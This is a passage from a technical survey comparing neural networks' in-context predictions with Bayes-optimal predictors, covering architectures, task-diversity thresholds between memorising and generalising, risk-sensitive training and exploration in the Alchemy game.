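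In the first test, they took a network trained with the known encoding and shuffled the 64 labels. The source was as predictable as before, but the labels no longer revealed the two independent coordinates. A predictor that still assumes independence cannot use the information that each apparent coordinate carries about the other. Over a long sequence, ignoring that information gives the predictor an average regret of

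$$\underbrace{H(U' \mid U) + H(V' \mid V)}_{\text{treating the coordinates separately}} \; - \underbrace{H(U', V' \mid U, V)}_{\text{using both together}},$$

where $U$ and $V$ are the coordinates according to the training encoding, primes mark their next values, and $H$ is the uncertainty in bits that remains once the values after the bar are known. For rows of depth four this comes to 2.237 bits. After 1,024 symbols, the two-layer network had a regret of 2.309 bits, compared with 0.066 when the labels were left alone.

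Comparing those two numbers overstates the network's gap from the optimum, because 2.237 is the limit for infinitely long sequences. On the same 1,024 symbols, the Bayesian predictor had a regret of 2.299, only 0.010 below the network's. The gap was wider early in the sequence. After 32 symbols, the two-layer network's regret was 0.209 bits above the Bayesian predictor's, and the four-layer networks' regret was 0.062 bits above it.

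The second test replaced the transition probabilities of one or both coordinates after 256 symbols, without any signal to the predictor. Kullback–Leibler divergences add up for independent coordinates, so two replacements should raise the Bayesian predictor's regret by twice as much as one. The network's regret rose by 0.350 bits after two replacements, against a prediction of 0.345, which is twice its own increase after one. Feder and Urbanke list the predicted figure among the quantities fixed by the source alone, but only the factor of two comes from theory. As they point out, any predictor that treats the coordinates separately and alike would show this doubling. The regret itself is better evidence for Bayesian behaviour, since after two replacements it was 0.416 bits for the network and 0.417 for the Bayesian predictor.

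The third test used sequences from the training distribution and measured predictions made just after a symbol had appeared for the first time. With a shared base, the rest of the sequence still helps predict what comes next. At depth one, after 64 symbols, the Bayesian predictor's loss was 0.799 bits lower than that of a uniform guess, and an eight-layer network's was 0.793 bits lower. With a uniform base, the rest of the sequence doesn't help, and the loss of a network trained on that source stayed within about 0.0005 bits of the uniform guess. A predictor that relied on overall symbol frequencies did 0.337 bits worse than the uniform guess.

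The last test measured how much predictors gain from the order of symbols. Feder and Urbanke trained one network on ordinary shared-base sequences and another on the same sequences with their symbols shuffled, so that the second could learn frequencies but not which symbol tends to follow which. At depth three, after 64 symbols, the network gained 0.263 bits from order and the Bayesian predictor gained 0.262. At depth zero, order carries no information, and the theory correctly predicted that looking for it would make predictions worse. After 32 symbols, the penalty was 0.031 bits for the Bayesian predictor but about twice that for the two networks, at 0.067 and 0.061 bits.

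The clearest failure came from one of the simplest sources, the two-coin mint. A network trained on it received 128 flips of the 0.2 coin and then flips of the 0.8 coin. By the time of the switch, the Bayesian odds in favour of the 0.2 coin are typically about $10^{46}$ to 1, and it takes roughly another 128 flips to cancel them. The network adapted sooner, and after 228 flips its regret was 0.174 bits lower than the Bayesian predictor's. It departed from Bayes' rule here, perhaps because distinguishing enormous odds from merely large ones would barely have reduced its training loss. The network's agreement with the Bayesian predictor on shuffled labels therefore can't be assumed to hold for other departures from the training distribution.

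### Do some architectures fail?

Feder and Urbanke tested only transformers. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* compared transformers with an LSTM, Mamba, and a plain feed-forward network that receives the whole history at once. Mamba is a selective state-space model, a recurrent network that updates its memory linearly at each step, using coefficients computed from the current input.

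The comparison used three tasks. In the first, a sequence revealed a one-to-one mapping between 20 inputs and 20 outputs, one pair at a time, and the optimal forecast gave equal probability to every unused output. The second used a five-state hidden Markov model, with new probabilities stated at the start of each sequence. In the third, the network saw 16 cue-target pairs and then had to predict the target for a given cue. For the first two tasks, the table shows the average difference in bits between the entropy of the network's forecast and that of the exact forecast.

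| Design | One-to-one mapping | Hidden Markov model | Recall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.007 | 0.049 | 100% |
| Mamba | 0.010 | 0.024 | 97.8% |
| LSTM | 0.009 | 0.411 | 0.5% |
| Feed-forward | 1.85 | 0.40 | chance |

The paper concludes that LSTMs can accumulate evidence about something fixed, but cannot update beliefs about a changing state or look up an earlier item by its content. It calls this a theorem, but supports it only with experiments.

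The paper's results depend heavily on training and configuration. Its best transformer for the hidden Markov task had an error of 0.000075 bits, while the one in the table, with almost the same number of weights, had an error of 0.049 bits. That is a factor of about 650 within one design, compared with a factor of two between the transformer and Mamba and a factor of eight between the transformer and the LSTM. Recurrent networks have also come close to optimal forecasts on other hidden Markov models, as the previous section described. The recall task is also within what an LSTM could store. Sixteen pairs, with 256 possible cues and 256 possible targets, amount to 256 bits, which a memory of more than a hundred numbers can hold in principle. The paper acknowledges that its results describe what each design achieved under standard training, and that other training might narrow the gaps. Isolating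 the effect of architecture would require tuning each design separately and comparing the best results.

Because equal entropies don't guarantee equal forecasts, the paper also compared full distributions for its best transformers. On the hidden Markov task, it reports an average divergence of 0.00016 bits and a total variation distance (half the sum of the absolute differences in probability) of 0.018. These figures are inconsistent, because by Pinsker's inequality a distance of 0.018 requires a divergence of at least 0.0009 bits. Either divergence would be small.

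Zhang and Xing (2026) make a stronger claim for state-space models in *Bayesian Optimality of In-Context Learning with Selective State Spaces*. They study systems in which a hidden state changes linearly with normally distributed noise. If the system's parameters are known, the Kalman filter computes the exact posterior distribution of the state. Zhang and Xing argue that a meta-trained selective state-space model approaches the Bayes-optimal predictor as the context grows, and that it has strictly lower error than a transformer when the measurement noise is correlated over time.

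The first result assumes that the network is expressive enough and that training reaches the global optimum, which are two of the premises in doubt. The second depends on what counts as a transformer. Zhang and Xing represent it by the prediction $y$ that minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} \|y - x_i\|^2 + \lambda\|y\|^2, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad y = \frac{1}{k+\lambda}\sum_{i=1}^{k} x_i.$$

This estimate is an average of all the observations, shrunk towards zero. It ignores their order, so a filter predictably beats it on a moving target. The matching experiment compared the state-space model with a single layer of linear attention, which leaves out the softmax that ordinary attention uses to compute its weights. The linear attention layer's error levelled off above the optimum, while the state-space model's error approached it.

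Ordinary transformers don't have this limitation. *Can a Transformer Represent a Kalman Filter?* (Goel and Bartlett, 2023) constructs a transformer with softmax attention that follows the Kalman filter with a small error that does not grow over time. Training can produce something similar, at least on some systems. In *Transformers as Implicit State Estimators* (2024), a trained transformer's error on linear systems approached the Kalman filter's as the context grew.

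Zhang and Xing ran one experiment with a less restricted transformer, on text generated by a hidden Markov model with 50 states. Mamba kept its accuracy beyond 200 characters, while the transformer's accuracy peaked and then declined. This agrees with Mamba's lead in the table above, but like that result, it comes from a single comparison between small networks, so the gap could come from a limit of the transformer's design or from a poor training run.

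### What happens with more examples

A network can also fall behind the optimal predictor as its context grows. *Technical Debt in In-Context Learning* (Joo and Klabjan, 2025) measures this with a performance ratio, which is the number of examples a network needs to reach a given error divided by the number the Bayes-optimal predictor needs. A ratio of 1.2 means the network needs 20% more examples.

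Joo and Klabjan trained 12-layer transformers on noisy curves made of sines and cosines, with an unknown highest frequency between 1 and 10. The Bayes-optimal predictor for this task fits a regression for each possible frequency limit and averages the ten fits, weighting each by its posterior probability. The transformers were trained on prompts of 50 examples, at nine combinations of noise and signal strength, and tested on prompts of up to 100.

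The average ratio was at most 1.1 for error levels that the transformers reached with about 19 examples, but it rose to about 1.2 at stricter levels and 1.45 at the strictest. The transformers also did worse than methods that use less computation and choose a single frequency limit by a standard statistical criterion. At strict error levels, the transformers missed the target in about a fifth of the settings, even with three times as many examples as the best method needed.

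The rising ratio doesn't mean that the forecasts got worse. Suppose the Bayesian predictor's avoidable error after $t$ examples is $C/t$, and the network's is always larger by a constant $\varepsilon$. To reach an error of $q$, the Bayesian predictor needs $C/q$ examples and the network needs $C/(q-\varepsilon)$, so

$$\text{ratio} = \frac{q}{q-\varepsilon} = \frac{1}{1-\varepsilon/q}.$$

The ratio is 1.1 when the gap is 9% of the target error, 1.45 when it is 31%, and infinite when the target error falls to $\varepsilon$. A constant Bayes gap is therefore enough to produce the whole pattern, and Joo and Klabjan found that the gap levelled off after a few examples.

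Joo and Klabjan call the loss of efficiency intrinsic to in-context learning, which goes further than their proof. The proof derives the growing inefficiency from an assumption that the gap stays above some positive value as the examples accumulate. Feder and Urbanke's results show that this assumption can fail over the range of lengths used in training, since the eight-layer networks' gap on the hidden encoding shrank tenfold between 256 and 1,024 symbols. With a shared base at depth zero, the results look more like Joo and Klabjan's. In one run, the gap fell only from 0.0047 to 0.0041 bits while the Bayesian predictor's regret fell by two thirds, so the gap grew from 6% to 15% of that regret.

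Comparing errors within and beyond the trained length helps separate the effect of long contexts from that of unfamiliar ones. In Joo and Klabjan's experiments, some of the inefficiency was already present at the trained length of 50 examples, where the ratio was between 1.1 and 1.2. The gap grew sharply beyond 100 examples. Training on prompts of 100 or 200 examples reduced the gap, especially in long contexts, as did using larger networks, but neither eliminated it.

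The best transformer in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* shows a much sharper break on the hidden Markov task. Its average entropy error rose from 0.000075 bits over the 20 trained steps to 0.0125 over 30 steps and 0.0288 over 50. The 30-step average includes the 20 steps on which the network was almost perfect, so the error on steps 21 to 30 must have averaged about 0.037 bits, some 500 times the error within the trained length. The paper nevertheless takes the smooth growth of the error as strong evidence that the network had learned an update that works at any position. One likely cause of the larger error is that this transformer learns a separate code for each position, and training on 20 steps leaves the later codes untrained. A variant without attention in its top two layers had an error of only 0.0016 bits over the trained length but 0.555 over 30 steps, so good results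 at the trained length are a poor guide to results on longer sequences.

Removing the position codes avoids that problem but can create another. Cannella, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Universal priors*, analyse transformers with no position codes in which every position can attend to every other. The output for an item then depends only on that item and on the proportions of the different items in the input, not on their number. If such a network is Bayes-optimal for inputs of length $n$ and receives $m$ items instead, it treats their proportions as if they came from $n$ observations. In effect, it uses a fractional posterior:

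$$P_{n/m}(\theta \mid x) \propto P(\theta)\,P(x \mid \theta)^{n/m}.$$

Cannella and colleagues use this to explain why transformers continue to work beyond their trained length. It also implies an error that more data cannot remove. A network that followed Laplace's rule for 50 flips in this way would forecast a coin with a bias of 0.9 at about $46/52$, or 0.885, however many flips it saw, a regret of 0.0017 bits per flip. Joo and Klabjan's transformers also had no position codes, so this error could contribute to their losses beyond 50 examples. But the argument doesn't apply directly, because each position in those transformers could attend only to earlier ones and training covered every length up to 50. It also can't explain the inefficiency they found within the trained length.

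## Optimal for the training tasks or for the intended ones

Most of the networks in the previous section trained on a fresh task in every sequence, so the training distribution was the one the researchers cared about. Many training sets instead repeat a limited number of tasks, although the designer wants the network to handle any task of the same kind. The training tasks and the intended tasks then have different Bayes-optimal predictors, and a network can't match both.

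### Two optima for one training run

Suppose the designer draws $M$ tasks once from a wide family and trains the network only on those. The memorising predictor is Bayes-optimal for this set. Its prior gives each of the $M$ tasks probability $1/M$ and every other task zero. The generalising predictor is Bayes-optimal for the whole family and does not depend on which tasks the designer drew.

The first section compared two such predictors. Its two-coin mint, with biases 0.2 and 0.8, can be treated as a training set of two coins drawn from the uniform mint. The memorising predictor is then the Bayesian predictor for those two coins, which does badly on a new coin with a bias of 0.4. The generalising predictor is Laplace's rule.

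Much of the research uses linear regression. A task is a list of $D$ numbers, $w$, and each example consists of $D$ inputs $x$ and an output $y = w \cdot x$ plus normal noise with variance $\sigma^2$. In the family, the entries of $w$ are independent and follow a standard normal distribution. Both predictors estimate $w$ from the examples so far and apply the estimate to the next input. The memorising predictor averages the stored tasks $w^{(1)}, \dots, w^{(M)}$, weighted by their posterior probabilities:

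$$\hat w_{\text{mem}} = \sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i\, w^{(i)}, \qquad p_i = \frac{\exp\!\big(-\tfrac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j (y_j - w^{(i)}\!\cdot x_j)^2\big)}{\sum_{l=1}^{M} \exp\!\big(-\tfrac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j (y_j - w^{(l)}\!\cdot x_j)^2\big)}.$$

The generalising predictor is ridge regression, an ordinary least-squares fit pulled slightly towards zero:

$$\hat w_{\text{gen}} = (X^\top X + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} X^\top y,$$

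where $X$ has one row of inputs per example. The stored tasks don't appear in this formula.

Suppose there is one input, the noise variance is 0.25, and the two stored tasks are $w = -1$ and $w = 0.5$. After a single example with $x = 1$ and $y = 1$, the memorising estimate is 0.499 and the ridge estimate is 0.8. The memorising estimate is therefore almost exact if the true value of $w$ is 0.5. If the true value is 1, the ridge estimate approaches it with more examples, while the memorising estimate stays at 0.5.

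### A threshold in the number of tasks

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) were the first to show that training can end near the generalising predictor even though the memorising one has the lower training loss. They trained eight-layer transformers on regression tasks with eight inputs and up to 16 examples per sequence, and varied the number of training tasks, $M$, up to about a million. Each network received 128 million sequences, each with new inputs and noise.

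With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformers performed like the memorising predictor and did badly on new tasks. With more training tasks, their errors moved towards those of ridge regression. The transformers then did much better than the memorising predictor on new tasks and somewhat worse on the training tasks.

The researchers then trained the networks on more sequences from the same tasks. With fewer than about 16,000 tasks, this brought the networks closer to the memorising predictor, as one would expect for any network. With about 32,000 tasks or more, it brought them closer to ridge regression instead. At 32,000 tasks, each task had already supplied about 3,900 sequences, so the networks had had many opportunities to memorise.

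The two predictors also still differed clearly on the training tasks. If both give full probability distributions for the outputs, then over 16 examples a memorising predictor with 32,768 tasks loses at most 15 bits more than someone who knows the task, by the bound from Li and Teng given earlier. Ridge regression loses about 22 bits more than the same baseline. A network that learns ridge regression here therefore predicts worse on its own training distribution than one that memorises the tasks.

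Raventós and colleagues tested two simpler explanations. One was that the networks had memorised the training tasks imprecisely, which would blur the prior and help on new tasks. But the networks still beat a memorising predictor whose stored tasks had been blurred by the amount that worked best on new tasks. The other was that the networks needed more training. A smaller transformer, with a threshold between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks, kept the same threshold when trained four times as long. This is evidence against undertraining but doesn't rule it out, since every run was finite and ended with a decaying learning rate.

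The threshold also depends on the model and how it is trained. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, lowered the threshold but made the model somewhat less accurate. Adding layers to the smaller transformer raised it. The threshold grew only moderately as the problem got harder, from roughly 16,000 tasks with eight inputs to 65,000 with 32, even though a fixed number of tasks covers the space of possible tasks far more thinly with 32 inputs.

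### Generalising first, memorising later

Below the threshold, a network may come close to the generalising predictor before it memorises, which is called transient generalisation. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) tracks this in two-layer transformers on a similar regression problem. With 16 to 128 training tasks, the loss on new tasks first fell towards that of ridge regression, then rose again as the networks specialised. With 362 or more, the networks reached ridge regression and stayed there until training ended. With 182 or 256, they finished in between.

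Stopping training early can therefore produce a better network for the intended tasks than training for longer, even while the training loss is still falling. Researchers using the same network, data and loss can also reach opposite conclusions about which optimum training finds, depending on when during training they test the network.

Carroll and colleagues explain the sequence by a trade-off between loss and complexity. In a Bayesian analysis of a network's weights, the support for a solution with loss $L$ after $n$ samples depends mainly on

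$$nL + \lambda \log n,$$

where lower is better and $\lambda$ measures complexity, roughly as the number of weights that the solution has to set precisely. Since $n$ grows faster than $\log n$, a simple solution with a higher loss can win at first and lose later. Their estimates of $\lambda$ for finished networks rose with the number of tasks and passed the value for ridge regression at about the point where transience began, as the explanation requires. Above 32 tasks, however, the estimates levelled off, possibly because the networks had memorised only approximately.

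The theory describes Bayesian inference over weights, but the networks were trained by gradient descent. It also implies that networks should eventually end up memorising the training tasks whenever their number is finite, but above the threshold they didn't. Carroll and colleagues list limited capacity and insufficient training among the possible reasons and leave the question open.

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, turn the same trade-off into numerical predictions. They trained transformers on regression, on a classification task, and on draws from urns with balls of several colours, which are coins with more than two sides. They model a network's forecast as a weighted average of the two predictors, $pM + (1-p)G$, where $M$ and $G$ stand for the memorising and generalising forecasts, and

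$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L \;-\; \ln 2\,\big(K_M^{\beta} - K_G^{\beta}\big).$$

Here $N$ is the amount of training, and $\Delta L$ is how much lower the memorising predictor's loss is than the other predictor's on the training tasks. $K_M$ and $K_G$ are the sizes of the two predictors as compressed files, including any stored tasks. The constants $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are fitted to the networks' forecasts.

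Early in training the second term dominates, and it favours the generalising predictor because a list of tasks takes up space. As $N$ grows, the first term catches up. Setting the two equal gives the time at which memorising takes over:

$$N^* = \left[\frac{\ln 2\,(K_M^{\beta} - K_G^{\beta})}{\gamma\,\Delta L}\right]^{1/(1-\alpha)}.$$

If $\alpha$ is 0.5, doubling the ratio in brackets quadruples the time. Adding tasks increases the ratio in two ways, by making the list longer and by reducing the advantage of having it. On this account, the threshold found by Raventós and colleagues is the number of tasks at which $N^*$ begins to exceed the length of the training run.

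The fit is impressive for a formula with only three constants. Wurgaft and colleagues repeated the fit for 72 combinations of task and network settings, with 11 training runs in each. On average, the formula explained 97% of the variation in the regression forecasts, and its values of $p$ correlated at 0.98 or above with a measure of where the networks lay between the two predictors. As the formula predicted, the crossover times rose more than proportionally with the number of tasks, although the last two came later than predicted.

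The formula also fits some results poorly. With a constant learning rate, some networks stopped changing before they reached the memorising predictor, which contradicts the formula. Lowering the rate during training could fix this, but in one regression experiment it worked with 500 warm-up steps and failed with 5,000. In three classification conditions, the researchers had to multiply the estimated size of the generalising predictor's code by five to get a good fit.

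Wurgaft and colleagues say one of their results refutes the claim that networks above the threshold only get closer to ridge regression. In their runs with 256 and 512 tasks, the outputs moved closer to both predictors during training, apparently faster towards the memorising one. This weakens the case for a permanent threshold, but it doesn't show that these networks would eventually have memorised, because any crossover would have come after the 100,000 steps of training.

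Two predictors may also be too few to describe what networks learn. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) studies a task that a network can solve either from the context or from memorised labels. After long training, the network used an unexpected hybrid of the two. The researchers found that strategies can help each other develop as well as compete, so one may appear temporarily because it shares useful parts with another. A formula that weighs only the loss and complexity of finished strategies doesn't account for how they help each other develop.

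### Four phases and two thresholds

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) looked inside the networks to find what sets the thresholds (*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*). They drew $K$ Markov chains with ten symbols each once, before training, and trained two-layer transformers on sequences from those chains. The transformers' forecasts matched one of four Bayesian predictors, depending on $K$ and the length of training, and they traced a different mechanism for each.

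| Phase | Basis of the forecast | Main mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Generalising, single symbols | How often each symbol has occurred | First attention layer averages over the sequence |
| Memorising, single symbols | Which training chain fits these frequencies | The same average, then retrieval of a stored chain |
| Generalising, pairs | What has followed the current symbol so far | Induction head |
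| Memorising, pairs | Which training chain fits the observed pairs | Task recognition head |

An induction head uses two attention layers. The first attaches to each position the symbol before it. The second finds the positions that follow earlier occurrences of the current symbol and reads the symbols there. Together they count what has followed the current symbol in this sequence, a method that works for any chain.

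The task recognition head starts the same way but then encodes each pair of neighbouring symbols and averages the codes over the whole sequence. This average, called a task vector, identifies the chain, and the last fully connected layer combines it with the current symbol to produce the stored probabilities. Gibson and colleagues tested this by inserting the task vector from one chain's sequence into a sequence from another chain. The forecasts then followed the first chain's probabilities. Simple decoders also recovered the posterior over the training chains from the task vectors better than they recovered the pair statistics.

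The networks always began by generalising from single symbols. With fewer than about 94 chains, they then memorised. With more, they abruptly switched to generalising from pairs, but still memorised eventually if the number of chains was below a second threshold, estimated at about 7,000. Above that threshold, Gibson and colleagues expect the network to generalise indefinitely. The estimate of 7,000 is extrapolated from how the time before memorising took over grew as chains were added. Extrapolating from the share of chains that the networks memorised gives about 5,000.

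The lower threshold depends on whether the network forms an induction head or memorises the chains first. The induction head takes about the same amount of training however many chains there are, while memorising takes longer with more chains. When Gibson and colleagues slowed the learning of the induction head without changing the network's design or the data, the threshold roughly doubled. When they sped up memorising by giving the network the identity of the chain, the threshold rose tenfold. Near 94 chains, among networks that differed only in their random initial weights, some memorised the chains and others used the induction head, with few intermediate cases.

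The upper threshold seems to come from limited capacity. In a simplified model of the task recognition head, removing one hidden layer from the part that turns task vectors into forecasts cut the threshold by a factor of ten. If both explanations are right, they would explain why some studies found a competition between speeds and others a limit on storage.

The simplified model has no induction head, but with enough chains and a large enough task vector, it still came close to the generalising predictor. We therefore can't tell which of the two mechanisms produced a forecast from the fact that it matches the generalising predictor.

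### Suboptimal, or optimal for something else?

Raventós and colleagues call the transformers above the threshold non-Bayesian because they depart from the Bayes-optimal predictor for the training tasks. Wurgaft and colleagues reply that the right question is "under what assumptions is it Bayesian". The generalising predictor is Bayes-optimal for the family of tasks, and if complexity is penalised, choosing it can also be the rational response to the training data.

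Much of this dispute is over words. Both sides accept that such a network has a positive Bayes gap on the training tasks and a small one on the family, and these facts are compatible. The substantive question is whether the penalty explains anything.

Any behaviour is optimal under some loss function, because one can define a loss that is zero for that behaviour and very large for everything else. Choosing the prior freely creates much the same problem, since nearly any set of forecasts after one history fits some prior. The claim that a network is optimal under a different prior or loss is therefore testable only if something other than the behaviour being explained determines that prior or loss.

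A proposed prior can be tested by inferring it from some of a network's forecasts and checking whether it predicts the others. *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* estimates such a prior from a network's own samples, by a method described later. The formula of Wurgaft and colleagues, if read as a prior over tasks, would do poorly on this test, because its weight $p$ depends on the training and stays the same throughout a sequence. In the example of the two stored coins, after 40 heads in 100 flips, the memorising predictor forecasts 0.2 and the generalising one 0.402, so the formula gives 0.301 if $p$ is one half. A Bayesian who began with even odds on "one of the two stored coins" and "any coin" would by then favour the second by more than 8,000 to 1, and would forecast 0.402.

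Sequences from unfamiliar tasks could therefore distinguish a fixed mixture from Bayesian updating. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted their formula to sequences from the training tasks, where the two predictors disagree less, and suggest testing unfamiliar sequences next.

To test a complexity penalty, researchers would have to choose the measure of complexity before seeing the networks' behaviour, fit any constants on some runs and predict others, and predict what happens when someone changes the training without changing the loss or complexity of either predictor. Wurgaft and colleagues chose a reasonable measure in advance, the compressed file size, but added the factor of five afterwards as a correction. They did well on the second requirement, since their formula also predicted runs that they had left out of the fit.

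The account looks weakest on the third. In the experiment of Gibson and colleagues, slowing the induction head changed neither how much storage the competing predictors need nor how well they forecast, yet it moved the threshold by a factor of two. Refitting the constants, which Wurgaft and colleagues say depend on the learning dynamics, could accommodate this result, but a formula whose constants must be refitted after every intervention can't predict the effect of the next one. The formula also gives one answer per training condition, which is hard to reconcile with the split between identical networks near 94 chains. These experiments used a different task, so they don't refute the formula where it was fitted. They do suggest that the complexity account is a good summary of how training usually goes, but not evidence that training optimises such a trade-off.

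### When the designer doesn't want the training optimum

More or better training tasks bring the optimal solution for training closer to the optimal solution for the intended tasks. They don't help if the designer dislikes how a Bayes-optimal agent behaves even on the intended tasks. Grau-Moya, Delétang and colleagues (2022) point out in *Beyond Bayes-optimality* that such an agent is neutral to risk and ambiguity, while people usually are not.

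Risk means uncertainty with known probabilities. A Bayes-optimal agent maximises expected reward, so it is indifferent between a sure payoff of 0 and an equal chance of winning or losing 1. Ambiguity means that the probabilities or payoffs are unknown, for example when a box contains marbles of a colour whose payoff has not been revealed. A Bayesian agent assigns a prior to the unknown payoff. If that prior makes −1, 0 and +1 equally likely, the agent is indifferent between the box and a sure 0, just as it would be if those odds were known.

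A pessimistic prior is not enough to produce caution, as Grau-Moya and colleagues show with an argument based on the work of the economist Daniel Ellsberg. If green marbles win 1 and red ones lose 1, a prior that expects mostly red can explain why someone avoids a box with an unknown mixture of the two. When the payoffs are swapped, the same prior makes the unknown box attractive, but an ambiguity-averse person still avoids it. Keeping several priors and judging each option by its worst case explains both choices.

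Their remedy for risk is to rig the training environment. When the agent takes action $a$, the environment draws outcome $o$ with probability

$$\rho(o \mid a) \propto T(o \mid a)\, e^{\beta V(o)},$$

where $T$ gives the true probabilities and $V$ is the agent's own current estimate of the outcome's value. A negative $\beta$ makes outcomes that the agent values highly less likely. For small $\beta$, the agent learns to value an action at about its mean value plus $\beta$ times the variance. With $\beta = -0.5$, the gamble for ±1 comes up as a loss 73% of the time in training, so the agent learns to value it at −0.46. The approximation gives −0.5. At test time the gamble is fair again, but the agent still declines it in favour of a sure 0.

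In the experiments, agents chose between a box with a guaranteed payoff and one with a mixture of ten marbles. With $\beta = -1$ they mostly took the guaranteed payoff, and they took more risks as $\beta$ increased. Agents trained with $\beta = 0$ were nearly risk-neutral. The researchers suspect that the remaining gap is a side effect of the learning algorithm, which is known to overestimate values.

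These agents are not Bayes-optimal for the real game, but their training still pushes them towards the highest expected reward in the rigged one, where the designer has changed which behaviour is optimal. Changing the reward can also change how an optimal agent treats risk. For example, an agent that maximises the expected logarithm of its wealth is risk-averse about money but risk-neutral about the logarithm.

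To respond to ambiguity, an agent must be able to detect that something is unfamiliar. Grau-Moya and colleagues trained 20 agents separately on boxes with red, white and green marbles. The agents' estimates agreed for these colours but varied for a colour they had not seen. Another agent then learned to choose boxes using the mean and spread of the 20 estimates, with blue marbles added as an example of something unfamiliar. When later given boxes with yellow marbles, which were new to the whole system, this agent avoided them if the blue marbles had brought low rewards and sought them out if the rewards had been high.

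The attitude to the unknown thus came from experience with one earlier unfamiliar case, and would be wrong if the next one had different rewards. The method also depends on the 20 agents making different errors. If they all made the same confident mistake about yellow marbles, their estimates would agree and the last agent would treat the box as familiar.

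## Agents that learned to explore badly

The cautious agents in the previous section missed the highest expected reward because their designers had deliberately skewed the training. Other agents miss it even though training rewards exactly what the designer wants. This happens mostly in tasks that require exploration. In the earlier game with the sure payment, the Bayes-optimal agent gave up a little reward for information it could use in the next round. Giving up that reward helps only if the agent can use the information.

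Agents sometimes learn to explore well. The bandit players of Mikulik and colleagues performed almost as well as a good reference player, but in richer tasks some agents did barely better than random.

### A game with hidden rules

*Alchemy* (Wang, King and colleagues, 2021) introduced a game to test whether meta-trained agents can work out hidden rules. In each round the agent gets three stones and twelve potions. Dipping a stone into a potion uses up the potion and may change the stone's size, colour or shape, and with them its value, which is −3, −1, 1 or 15 points. The agent collects a stone's points by dropping it into a cauldron. An episode has ten rounds. The stones and potions are new in every round, but the rules change only between episodes.

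The paper calls each possible set of rules a chemistry. There are 167,424 chemistries, the product of 109 patterns of possible transformations, 48 ways to assign effects to the potions' colours, and 32 ways to assign appearances to the stones. All of them share some regularities. For example, potion colours come in fixed pairs with opposite effects, so seeing what red does also reveals what green does. An agent that has learned these regularities over many episodes needs only a few experiments to identify a new chemistry.

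Wang and colleagues trained two agents, VMPO and IMPALA, on a 3D version of the game. They also trained VMPO on a symbolic version, where the agent receives a list of features and only has to choose a stone and where to put it. They compared these agents with three hand-built ones. The random heuristic dips each stone into random potions until it is worth 15 points. The ideal observer tracks every chemistry that is still possible and searches all action sequences to the end of the round. The oracle is given the chemistry from the start.

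| Agent | Mean score per episode |
|---|---|
| IMPALA, 3D | 140.2 |
| Random heuristic | 145.7 |
| VMPO, symbolic | 155.4 |
| VMPO, 3D | 156.2 |
| Ideal observer | 284.4 |
| Oracle | 288.5 |

After a billion training episodes, the symbolic agent had closed only 7% of the score gap between the random heuristic and the ideal observer. The ideal observer doesn't plan beyond the current round, so a Bayes-optimal agent might score slightly more, but it could not beat the oracle, which scores only four points higher than the ideal observer. A good player therefore loses very few points by having to discover the chemistry.

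### What the Alchemy agent lacked

The agent collected informative evidence by accident and did not use it. Wang and colleagues calculated which chemistries an ideal observer could still consider possible after seeing the results of the agent's actions, and found that those results effectively revealed the chemistry. But the agent used as many potions in the last round as in the first, while the ideal observer used fewer in the last round. A model that ignores the opposite pairs also fitted the agent's choices better than one that exploits them.

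To find out what was missing, the researchers trained new agents with additional inputs. An agent that received the true chemistry scored very close to the ideal observer. One that received the ideal observer's belief state did slightly less well, but far better than the original agent. It also saved potions in later rounds and used the opposite pairs. Agents could act well once they had the rules, so the original agent's difficulty was inferring them from experience. In the 3D game, these inputs helped less unless the agent also received the symbolic observations, so agents there apparently also had trouble connecting the rules with what they saw.

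In another experiment, the network also had to predict during training how many stones with each visible feature and how many potions of each colour were on the table. The agent received no additional information at test time. The counts follow from the current observation and contain no information about the chemistry, yet with this extra task the symbolic agent's score approached the ideal observer's. Predicting the chemistry itself helped less, perhaps because it is about as hard as playing well.

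The main part of the network was the same with and without the prediction task, so it could represent a nearly optimal player, but training on reward alone had failed to find one. Wang and colleagues analysed only VMPO in this detail. They also tried only two or three values for each training setting they varied, so better settings might also have solved the problem. But Kuo and colleagues found the same pattern in their eleven-arm bandit, where agents consistently used what they discovered only if they also learned to predict.

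### Later attempts at Alchemy

*How to Learn and Represent Abstractions* (2021) simplified the game step by step until an agent learned the game's general principles. It attributes the earlier failures to inefficient exploration during training and an architecture badly suited to choosing items by their position. This explanation is compatible with the diagnosis of Wang and colleagues, because an agent that explores badly during training has less chance to learn inference.

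Pinon, Delvenne and Jungers (2022), in *A Model-Based Approach to Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, separated inference from action. They trained a transformer to predict the next observation and reward from a million episodes of random play, a thousandth of what VMPO had used. To choose each action, a search program then simulated possible futures with the transformer. The score depended heavily on the size of the search:

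| Search steps per action | Mean score per episode |
|---|---|
| 100 | 79.3 |
| 500 | 161.8 |
| 1,250 | 207.1 |
| 2,500 | 220.5 |
| 5,000 | 229.5 |
| 10,000 | 251.5 |

The best score closes 76% of the gap between the random heuristic and the ideal observer. The transformer could learn from random play because random potions already reveal a lot about the chemistry. Its training fits the optimality argument better than reward training, since it minimised log loss on data that did not depend on its own behaviour. The remaining gap could come from errors in the transformer's predictions or from too small a search. The score was still rising at the largest size tested.

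Language models can play a text version without training on the game. In *Exploring Exploration with Foundation Agents in Interactive Environments*, Sawyer, Ke and colleagues (2024) tested four models on ten episodes per condition. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini scored significantly higher than the random heuristic, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o did not. None of the four improved significantly between the first round and the last five. For Gemini, this seems to be because it had already learned enough to play well in the first round.

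The models did better when the prompt described the regularities that all chemistries share, and also when they had to summarise their observations after each round. With summaries, all but o4-mini improved significantly within an episode. A summary adds no evidence, so the models already had useful information in their input and weren't using it, much like VMPO. With only ten episodes per condition, however, the tests could easily have missed moderate improvements when the models didn't write summaries.

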